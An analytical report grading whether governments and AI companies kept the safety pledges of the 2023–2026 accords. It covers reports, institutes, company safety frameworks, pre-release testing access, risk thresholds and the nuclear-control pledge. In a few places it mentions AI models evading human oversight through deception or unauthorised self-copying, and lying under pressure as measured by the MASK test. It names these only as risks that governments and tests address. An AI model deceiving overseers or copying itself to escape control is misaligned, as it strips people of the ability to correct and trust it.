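# Why AI accords of 2023–2026 delivered reports and institutions but few behavioral constraints

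## The accords and the kinds of promise they made

Between July 2023 and November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a series of joint statements on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Some came from international summits and others from White House meetings. None is legally binding. In this report, an accord is any joint declaration, commitment or statement on AI that governments, companies or both have signed, whether or not it is legally binding.

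Most of the accords concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Politicians took up the subject quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In the UK, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the release added to worries that the government's light-touch approach to AI would not be enough. The government responded by founding an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models) and by hosting an international summit. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had suggested holding a global summit on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019.

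### The accords in date order

- July 2023, the White House voluntary commitments. Seven American companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden administration internal and external testing of their models before release, among other things. More companies joined later, all of them voluntarily.
- October 2023, the Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 governments agreed a voluntary code for organisations that develop advanced AI. Governments endorsed it, but companies are the ones who would have to follow it.
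- November 2023, Bletchley. The UK's summit drew 27 countries, by the count of Ritchie and colleagues, who describe its non-binding declaration as the first major international one on AI safety to carry both American and Chinese signatures.
- May 2024, Seoul. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement the next day; the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has both texts in full. Companies made separate voluntary promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), to which the government later added more names.
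- February 2025, Paris. Fifty-eight countries, China and India among them, signed the non-binding AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and the UK did not, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025).
- February 2026, New Delhi. Dozens of countries, this time with the United States as well as China, called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI in another non-binding declaration. Critics found it too generic to protect the public, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).
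- September 2026, the US–China understanding. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for incidents. It is the loosest fit to the word accord, since the terms come from a White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).
- September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page text on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in law, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains.
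- November 2026, the Paris Call. Governments and companies signed a declaration on evaluating models, sharing warnings and holding developers responsible. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

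The signatories changed from summit to summit. The United States signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi but signed neither of the Paris texts. China signed at Bletchley, at Paris in 2025 and at New Delhi, but signed neither of the Seoul government texts. As a result, it was often unclear at one summit who was responsible for promises made at the last. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the summits as an improvised sequence and wanted a more formal structure. They were fairly positive about the early results and said the series could get concrete commitments from governments and industry. They cited the Bletchley Declaration, the company commitments from Seoul and an international scientific report on AI safety. All three are documents, and when the paper was written, a week before the 2025 Paris summit, it was still unclear whether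 the commitments in them would hold.

Even the list of Paris Call signatories is a little uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society bodies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, for a total of nine governments, but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Late endorsements probably explain the extra governments, since the statement remained open, according to the Canadian page. The missing company is harder to explain. The wording also differs, with "verification" included among the areas that need urgent results in the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian text.

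### Deliverable pledges and constraint pledges

A deliverable pledge is a promise to publish a document, hold a meeting or set up a body. A constraint pledge is a promise that limits what the signatory may do or withhold. Constraint pledges include promises to pause development, to allow pre-deployment access and to agree risk thresholds. Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester, usually a government institute, examine a model before release. A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a developer may not build or release a model without adequate safeguards.

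A quick way to sort promises is by what keeping them would produce. A deliverable pledge produces something people can read, attend or visit, while a constraint pledge stops someone from doing or withholding something they could before.

The ministerial statement from Seoul contains a deliverable pledge and a constraint pledge, in neighbouring paragraphs near the end. In the deliverable pledge, ministers noted that an interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI was already out, resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk, and looked forward to the final version of this one before the next summit, in France. In the constraint pledge, they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the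 model capabilities that could pose such risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

The two promises are useful to compare because the same 27 countries and the EU made both on the same day, with the same deadline. The report was out by the time of the French summit. In November 2026, Stanciuc observed that the signatories of the Paris Call had still set no shared risk limits.

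Neither paragraph is a pure example of its type, though. Independent experts were writing the report, so ministers had little to do beyond not interfering. On thresholds, ministers hoped to have "proposals for consideration", which are documents, so this could fairly be called a deliverable pledge too. It seems better to count it as a constraint pledge, because a risk threshold exists only to stop somebody from doing something. But it is about as weak as a constraint pledge can be, since ministers only planned to collaborate on identifying limits that might later apply, mostly to companies and not to themselves.

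The companies made more direct promises at the same summit, in Seoul. Their promise to publish safety frameworks is a deliverable pledge. These frameworks are company policies on how they test frontier models and what they will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which is a constraint pledge and, on paper, a severe one. A company can therefore keep the first pledge by publishing a document, but may find out only years later whether it is willing to keep the second.

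### Sentences that promise nothing in particular

Most of what ministers signed at Seoul fits neither class. In the statement, they "recognize" something a dozen times, and they also encourage, affirm, acknowledge, note and commend. Of the seventeen numbered paragraphs after the preamble, only the two on the report and the thresholds include a date.

The statement also mentions thresholds earlier, in softer terms, when ministers acknowledge their role in identifying them. It is hard to see how a government could breach that wording, since it could do nothing about thresholds for ten years and still acknowledge its role. The later sentence includes a plan and a date, which an outsider can check.

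There are two ordinary reasons for this soft language. Diplomats avoid words like "shall" in non-binding texts so that nobody can later mistake the text for a treaty. Every government also has to accept every sentence, and its lawyers approve a mild verb more readily than a firm one. The Seoul ministers represented 27 countries as different as Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United States, and they referred in the preamble to their "different domestic capacities".

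Some of these sentences are useful even though they aren't promises. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 governments recognized in writing that a model might evade human oversight, through deception or by copying itself without permission. This had some value because governments that disagree about whether a risk exists will not get far in limiting it. But such a statement can't show whether a government keeps its promises.

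Firmer commitments often include escape clauses. Developers who signed the Paris Call committed to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This is still a constraint pledge, since a developer that refused all outside evaluation would be breaking it, but a developer might be able to keep it without changing its existing practices.

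### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

Each pledge gets one of four grades. It is kept if the signatories did what they promised, and partly kept if they did only some of it or only some of them did it. It has lapsed if they did none of it before the deadline passed or a signatory withdrew the promise. It is not yet due if the deadline is still ahead.

Pledges are easier to grade when they have deadlines. The White House said the next US–China exchange on AI would happen "by November 2026", so it will be possible to check then whether the two sides have met. Promises without dates are harder to grade because they can lapse only if somebody withdraws them. A signatory that cares about its record therefore has a reason to avoid deadlines. The text of the Paris Call contains no deadlines.

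These grades measure whether the signatory did what it said it would (compliance), not whether it behaved differently because of the promise (effect). A promise can have either without the other. At Seoul, leaders declared their support for "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, so a government that was already building one could comply without changing anything. Conversely, a company might promise to stop work on any model that crosses a risk threshold, hire a large testing team only because of that promise, and then break the promise when a model crosses the threshold.

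The scientific report shows how far apart delivery and influence can be in practice. The final version came out before the Paris summit of February 2025, as the Seoul ministers had hoped. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, says that participants discussed the report in a back room and that companies' safety frameworks were presented offsite in hotels. Officials may still have read the report and acted on it later, so its reception at one summit is only weak evidence about its influence. The grade for publishing it on time doesn't measure that influence.

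To judge a promise's effect, one has to guess what the signatory would have done without it. The difference between that and what the signatory promised is called the depth of commitment. Nobody can observe it directly, but one can sometimes infer it from the promise's wording, such as "existing and ongoing", or from the signatory's earlier plans. More often it takes an argument, and people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

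### The contrast and the explanations for it

The claim to test is that signatories mostly kept their deliverable pledges from these years, while letting most of their constraint pledges lapse or keeping them only in part. It could turn out to be an effect of counting. There are not many constraint pledges, and moving a borderline case like the Seoul thresholds from one class to the other changes the tally for both. If the contrast is real, there are five main explanations for it, and more than one could be true:

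- Signatories kept the promises that cost them little and asked for little they were not already doing, so the record mostly reflects how shallow those promises were.
- Race pressure, the incentive to drop a restraint because a rival that does not share it would gain, made constraint pledges too expensive to keep.
- Anyone can see whether a report has come out, but outsiders had no verification for most constraint pledges, meaning no way to establish whether a signatory was doing what it had promised.
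- Governments changed, or changed their minds, and the new leaders felt no duty to carry out restraints that their predecessors had agreed to.
- Reports, networks and testing bodies have to exist before anyone can agree or police a limit, so the constraints may be late and not dead.

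## Promises to publish, convene and set up bodies

Governments delivered nearly everything they had promised to publish, convene or set up, but companies did less well. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the most complete count, only twelve published one, some of them late. This is a little surprising, because writing a policy document costs far less than founding a testing institute or hosting a summit.

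### Reports, institutes and summits

The scientific report is the simplest case, and its grade is "kept". Countries agreed to back Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as its leader, and an interim edition came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The first full edition came out in time for the Paris summit and involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

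*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* noted that Bletchley also led to agreements to create AI safety institutes. The UK and the US each founded one, so both promises count as kept. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has a different remit, but it still tests models. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of it on 8 July. This testing requires technical staff and computing power, which somebody has to keep paying for long after the summit that announced the institute.

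The network of institutes is a much weaker test. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* lists it among the things governments agreed at Seoul. They promised only to form a network and announced it at the same summit, so the promise counts as kept almost automatically, regardless of how much work the members have done together.

Some deliverables were hardly promises. At the Paris summit, France launched Current AI, a body that funds AI in the public interest, with an initial $400 million from the French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce. The table below leaves it out because the organisers had the money before they made the announcement, and counting it as a promise kept would make the record look better than it is.

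In November 2023, it was not certain that there would be a second summit. Seoul hosted one six months later, followed by Paris and New Delhi. The French government named India as the next host during the Paris summit, and Geneva will host in 2027. By July 2026, hosts had been announced through 2028, according to an update from Velasco and colleagues. The promises to hold the summits that have already taken place count as kept, and the Geneva summit is not yet due.

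A summit needs a government that will pay for it and an office that will run it. In India, that office was the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*. Once a government has invited other countries' leaders for a particular week, it can't easily postpone the meeting. This also helped keep the scientific report on schedule, because ministers had tied it to the Paris summit.

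The summit series has much less to rely on between meetings. Velasco and colleagues found that its secretariat was still ad hoc and that each host set its own agenda. After New Delhi, Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said it would track what participants had agreed at all four summits and their progress, probably because no official body was already doing this well.

### The OECD's reporting framework

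The Hiroshima code of conduct came out in 2023 without a standard way for companies to report whether they were following it. In a March 2024 declaration, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does research and sets standards, to find one, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

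The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries. It launched the final version on 7 February 2025 and expected the first reports by 15 April, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first batch, with reports from 19 organisations. More arrived during the year, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* puts the total for the first round at 25.

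CADE named ten large companies that had pledged to take part in that round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All ten reported, going by the OECD's list and, for Google, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies on safety. Amazon's report appeared only at the end of October.

The second round has gone less smoothly. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form meant to attract smaller firms, and asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to report by 1 September. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, and the OECD (2026) published their names. By 30 November its list had 35 reports from 2026, ten more than in the whole first round, but only about 20 of the organisations that had pledged were on it. Amazon and the French AI company Mistral were among the pledged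 organisations missing from it.

So the OECD kept its own promise, while the organisations that signed up for version 2.0 have so far only partly kept theirs. Their record could still improve, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and the September date was only the cutoff for inclusion in the analysis.

A growing number of reports doesn't show that more frontier developers are taking part, because other kinds of organizations report too. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, reported in both rounds. Meta and xAI had not reported by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, though neither is among the companies that CADE or the OECD named as having pledged.

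The OECD needs fairly few resources to run the reporting system. It already had staff and a website, and it publishes the companies' reports without reviewing or verifying them. It also had a clear request from the G7 and a date for the first round. The companies had more work to do, but they mostly described what they were already doing.

### The missing safety frameworks

At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. The UK government added more names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, bringing the total to twenty. One of the late additions was MiniMax, a Chinese developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent (MLex, 2025).

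The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025. Anthropic did best, with a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the promise. All of the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had vague risk thresholds.

These grades combine whether a company published anything with whether the publication was good. Meta was among the ten even though it had released a framework just before the summit. We therefore can't use the tracker to count missing documents, and its letter grades depend on how strictly one organisation marked.

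Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) has the same total and names the twelve companies that did publish: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. The two counts probably aren't independent, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have taken theirs from METR.

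Not all twelve met the deadline. An earlier version of METR's list, made after the number of signatories had grown to twenty, had no framework from NVIDIA and only a draft from xAI. Anthropic, by contrast, had published its first policy in September 2023, eight months before promising to publish one.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the eight companies as having published nothing to fulfil the promise: the three Chinese firms, Mistral, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither because their documents don't set out how the company manages severe risks. A very generous count would include both and reach fourteen out of twenty, but the promise was about severe risks from frontier models, so twelve seems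 right.

In the UK government's press release from Seoul, Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit, but METR has never listed a framework from the company.

The count has barely moved since. METR still had the December 2025 figure on its site in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute looked at seven of the twenty signatories, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, and found that Z.ai and Mistral still had no published framework. One of the smaller companies may have published something since December without METR noticing, but the grade would still be "partly kept".

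Signatories may have delivered less than the count of twelve frameworks suggests. The companies had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%, three times the median. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that four of the leading developers had weakened or removed the commitments to pause in their frameworks.

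### Why eight companies did not publish

Cost is probably not the reason. Magic and Cohere both published frameworks, though they are much smaller than IBM or Samsung. Given the scores above, a weak framework was clearly acceptable, so a reluctant company could have met the deadline with a few cautious pages.

Domestic rules may be part of the answer for the three Chinese companies, but they cannot explain the other five. Providers of public-facing generative AI in China must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a separate set of safety commitments at home in December 2024. A firm that already answers to its own regulator may see little point in also publishing a policy for foreign governments. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized this attitude at Z.ai as "complete passivity".

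Some of the other companies may have decided that they no longer build frontier models, so the promise didn't apply to them. That would be reasonable, but they could have said so and asked to come off the list.

A company can take precautions without having a published framework. In June 2026, Z.ai still had none. In August, it said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 (the files that let anyone run the model) for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

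The most likely general explanation is that nobody was responsible for collecting the Seoul frameworks. Bengio and his team produced the scientific report, a ministry ran the New Delhi summit, and an office collected the first round of OECD reports. The Seoul frameworks had a firm deadline, but twenty companies were each supposed to write their own. The UK government kept the list of signatories, but its last recorded update, three days before the deadline, added new names. It left non-profits to count the published frameworks, and they can do little to a company beyond embarrassing it.

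The OECD's second round counts somewhat against this explanation. It too had an office to collect reports and a set date, yet more than half of those who pledged had not reported by the end of November. Many of them are small firms, for which even a simplified questionnaire is real work, and they may still report.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A covered company that publishes now may be complying with that law rather than keeping its Seoul commitment, so any rise in the count after that date would be weak evidence that the voluntary promise worked.

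| Pledge | Deadline | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report on advanced AI safety | Paris summit, February 2025 | Interim edition in May 2024, first full edition in time for the summit | Kept |
| UK and US safety institutes | Open-ended | Both founded; the US institute was still publishing assessments in July 2026 | Kept |
| International network of institutes | Open-ended | Formed at Seoul | Kept |
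| Further summits after Bletchley | Set by each host | Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Kept |
| Geneva summit | 2027 | Host announced | Not yet due |
| OECD reporting framework for the G7 code | First reports by 15 April 2025 | Launched 7 February 2025; 25 reports in the first round, 35 in 2026 | Kept |
| Reports from the 50 or more organisations that signed up for version 2.0 | 1 September 2026 for the next analysis, otherwise open | About 20 had reported by 30 November 2026 | Partly kept |
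| Safety frameworks from twenty companies | Paris summit, February 2025 | Twelve published by December 2025, some after the deadline | Partly kept |

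## Promises to hold back, give access and agree limits

The pledges to constrain behavior have a weaker record. Governments let their plan for common risk thresholds lapse. Companies partly kept their promises to give outside testers access to their models and to hold back dangerous models. Of these pledges, only a US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons seems to have survived intact, and it probably required little change from either country.

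### Shared risk thresholds

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the last day of the Seoul summit, countries agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would work together on the thresholds at which risks become severe.

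Ministers had signed something looser than that. Having proposals ready before the Paris summit of February 2025 was only an "ambition".

Elsewhere in the statement, which the Australian government reproduces, ministers had already named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They still needed to set a threshold for each. For weapons, that would have meant deciding how much help is too much, for what kind of person, and which test would measure it.

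No threshold proposal seems to have reached the Paris summit. In the summit statement, the signing governments noted the voluntary commitments from the two earlier summits but did not mention thresholds. There is no sign that anyone brought a threshold proposal to New Delhi a year later either. There were still no shared limits in November 2026.

The OECD and the network of safety institutes did some groundwork. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in the summer of 2024. That November, the network met in San Francisco, and its members agreed that a good risk assessment should have certain qualities, such as being transparent and reproducible. This helps testers compare results, but it doesn't settle how bad a result has to be before a developer has to stop. Officials may also have done more in private, such as circulating drafts.

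The grade for this pledge is "lapsed". The ministers had a reasonable case for waiting, since a threshold set too early could be wrong in ways that are hard to undo. They had also acknowledged, in the same paragraph as the pledge, that the science needed more data. But they had planned only to produce proposals for discussion, which could have been provisional.

This also left a gap in the companies' promises. Under the company commitments that the UK government published at Seoul, each company's thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" that its home government had joined. Such agreements exist, including the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but none contains a risk threshold for an AI model, so each company had to choose its own.

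### Access to unreleased models

Whether companies broke a promise on access depends on the version of the promise. In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes what may be the same commitment in firmer terms. It says that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before Bletchley to let the UK's testers evaluate their latest models before release.

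The UK government announced the Bletchley document as an agreed "plan for safety testing of frontier AI models", but the full text, *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer and does not commit any company to hand over an unreleased model. The participants were ten countries, the EU and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. They recognised the importance of working together on testing the next generation of models, and acknowledged that new models should be assessed both before and after release. Governments planned to build up their own testing capacity and share results where they could do so safely.

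Scully (2023), then a junior technology minister, gave Parliament a stronger account a week later. He told MPs that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", and he welcomed their commitments to let the new UK institute test models before deployment. The companies probably promised something in meetings or unpublished letters. But the government had just hosted the summit, so it had reason to describe the results generously.

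In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK institute test their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then its most powerful model, in March. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

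Clegg's objection is partly fair, since a company that gave dozens of governments a few weeks with every model would release very little. But in early 2024, hardly any governments had an institute that could have asked for such access.

Access improved later that year. Anthropic and OpenAI reached testing agreements with the American institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, reported several pre-deployment tests in its early period. MLex reported that the institute had tested 16 models in one year despite having no statutory footing. Some of the 16 were probably already on the market.

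In the US, access kept growing after the change of president. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI, the American testing centre within the standards agency NIST, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

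Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers were now taking part, but its count leaves out Meta. Participation was still voluntary, and Congress had not given the centre permanent legal standing.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but kept it from the public because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK institute was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement.

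Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and did not give it to the UK institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* called this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. That can't be right if Politico's account of Claude 3 was accurate, though it may have been the first time since such testing became routine. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He also pointed out that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

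Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If that was the policy, the UK's testing of Astra only weeks before is odd. American officials may have already finished testing that model, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

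The administration reportedly changed its mind within about three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report that developers could again give the UK early access without upsetting the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had confirmed the report when Reuters published.

The September request did not clearly break what governments had agreed at Bletchley. Each government there recognised a role in ensuring that models developed in its own country were tested, and planned to share results with others where it safely could. The company commitments from Seoul mention evaluations by home governments and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", which arguably gives Washington a say over whether a British tester sees an American model. When British ministers told Parliament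 about access in 2023, they mentioned only the companies' willingness to provide it.

Arrangements in the US are still changing too. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). It had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The testing centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

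The grade is "partly kept". Governments see far more unreleased models than they did in early 2024, and several companies have repeatedly handed over models without being legally required to. But the UK missed some important models, and its access now depends on the White House as well as on the companies. It seems fair to hold the companies to a promise of access even though the Bletchley text contains none from them, because they knew what ministers were telling Parliament and could have corrected them.

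### The promise not to develop or deploy

At Seoul, companies committed "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This commitment applied from the day they signed, so it has no deadline. It stops a company only if the company sets a threshold, finds that a model would cross it, and decides that no safeguard would bring the risk back down. The company makes each of these judgements itself, so it could release a very dangerous model without breaking its word if it believed its safeguards were good enough.

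*New voluntary commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the Seoul announcement, called the commitments more real than almost all the alternatives, but pointed out that they do not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also warned that a company could write a basically meaningless policy without people noticing.

The companies had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Many thresholds don't meet that standard, because they depend on words that sensible people could apply differently. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI puts a model in its "High" category for biology if the model could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Somebody at OpenAI has to decide what counts as meaningful, usually from tests that only approximate the real task.

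In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival's model already offers the same help, Meta can argue that its own does not "uniquely" enable the attack, so the limit may move as the rest of the industry advances.

xAI used numbers in its framework from August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider with access to the model could check this quite easily. Unfortunately, a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

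Companies have reached their thresholds, or come too close to rule it out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later. Both companies were following their frameworks, under which they add safeguards and then release the model. Neither case tested the promise to hold a model back, because each company concluded that its safeguards were adequate.

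Mythos comes closer, because Anthropic refused a general release and gave the danger as its reason, though it had already developed the model and gave selected organisations access. Z.ai's short delay with GLM-5.3 is a smaller example, though the company may have held back because of a danger it noticed, without a threshold that required it to. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 and shelved a planned release after internal safety tests.

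Companies sometimes hold back, but it is hard to say how much the Seoul promise influenced them. A company has its own reasons not to release a tool that could break into its customers' networks, including the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

By contrast, the eight signatories without a proper framework had nothing for the promise to apply to, unless they had private thresholds. Some companies that did publish frameworks later loosened their commitments to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and none withdrew from the Seoul commitments to do so. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" as long as the company explains the change publicly, so a company can rewrite its framework until very little would stop a release and still be a signatory.

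"Partly kept" seems the best grade, but it is the least certain one in the table below. A clear breach would be a signatory releasing a model whose risks it believed were above its own threshold. Nobody has shown that this happened, but nobody outside the companies is well placed to show it.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most prominent accusation that a company broke its Seoul commitments concerned a late safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled as experimental, without a safety report. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities, limits and testing. It published a fuller version at the end of April.

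In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release. Google told TIME that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had examined the model. According to TIME, Google had shared the model with the institute only after the release. A year earlier, Politico had reported that Google was the only company to have let the institute test models early.

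The letter is stronger on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording. At Seoul, companies promised to "provide public transparency" about how they were carrying out the commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. But they set no deadline for publishing a new model's test results, so Google could delay its report by a month without violating the text.

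That defence would be more convincing if the label "experimental" had limited who could use the model. Members of the public were already using it, and the label did not affect any harm it could cause. If companies can postpone safety reports by calling a release experimental, the promise of transparency does little in the weeks when people most need the information.

The complaint doesn't show that Google released a model above its own thresholds. When Google published the details, it reported that the model had reached none of the thresholds but had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. This meant Google thought a later model might soon cross the cyberattack threshold. By then, the public had been using the model for about a month without this information.

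### Nuclear weapons and military AI

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They set no deadline and no way to check compliance. "Affirming the need" is also soft wording, like the sentences from Seoul that promise nothing specific. It still seems fair to count this as a constraint pledge, because a country that let an AI system decide on a nuclear launch would clearly have broken it.

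Nobody has publicly reported that either country has broken the pledge, so the grade is "kept". The evidence is thin, because neither country lets outsiders inspect how it would order a nuclear strike. The pledge also added nothing new on the American side, since the Pentagon had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. China had been less explicit in public, so its agreement provided more new information.

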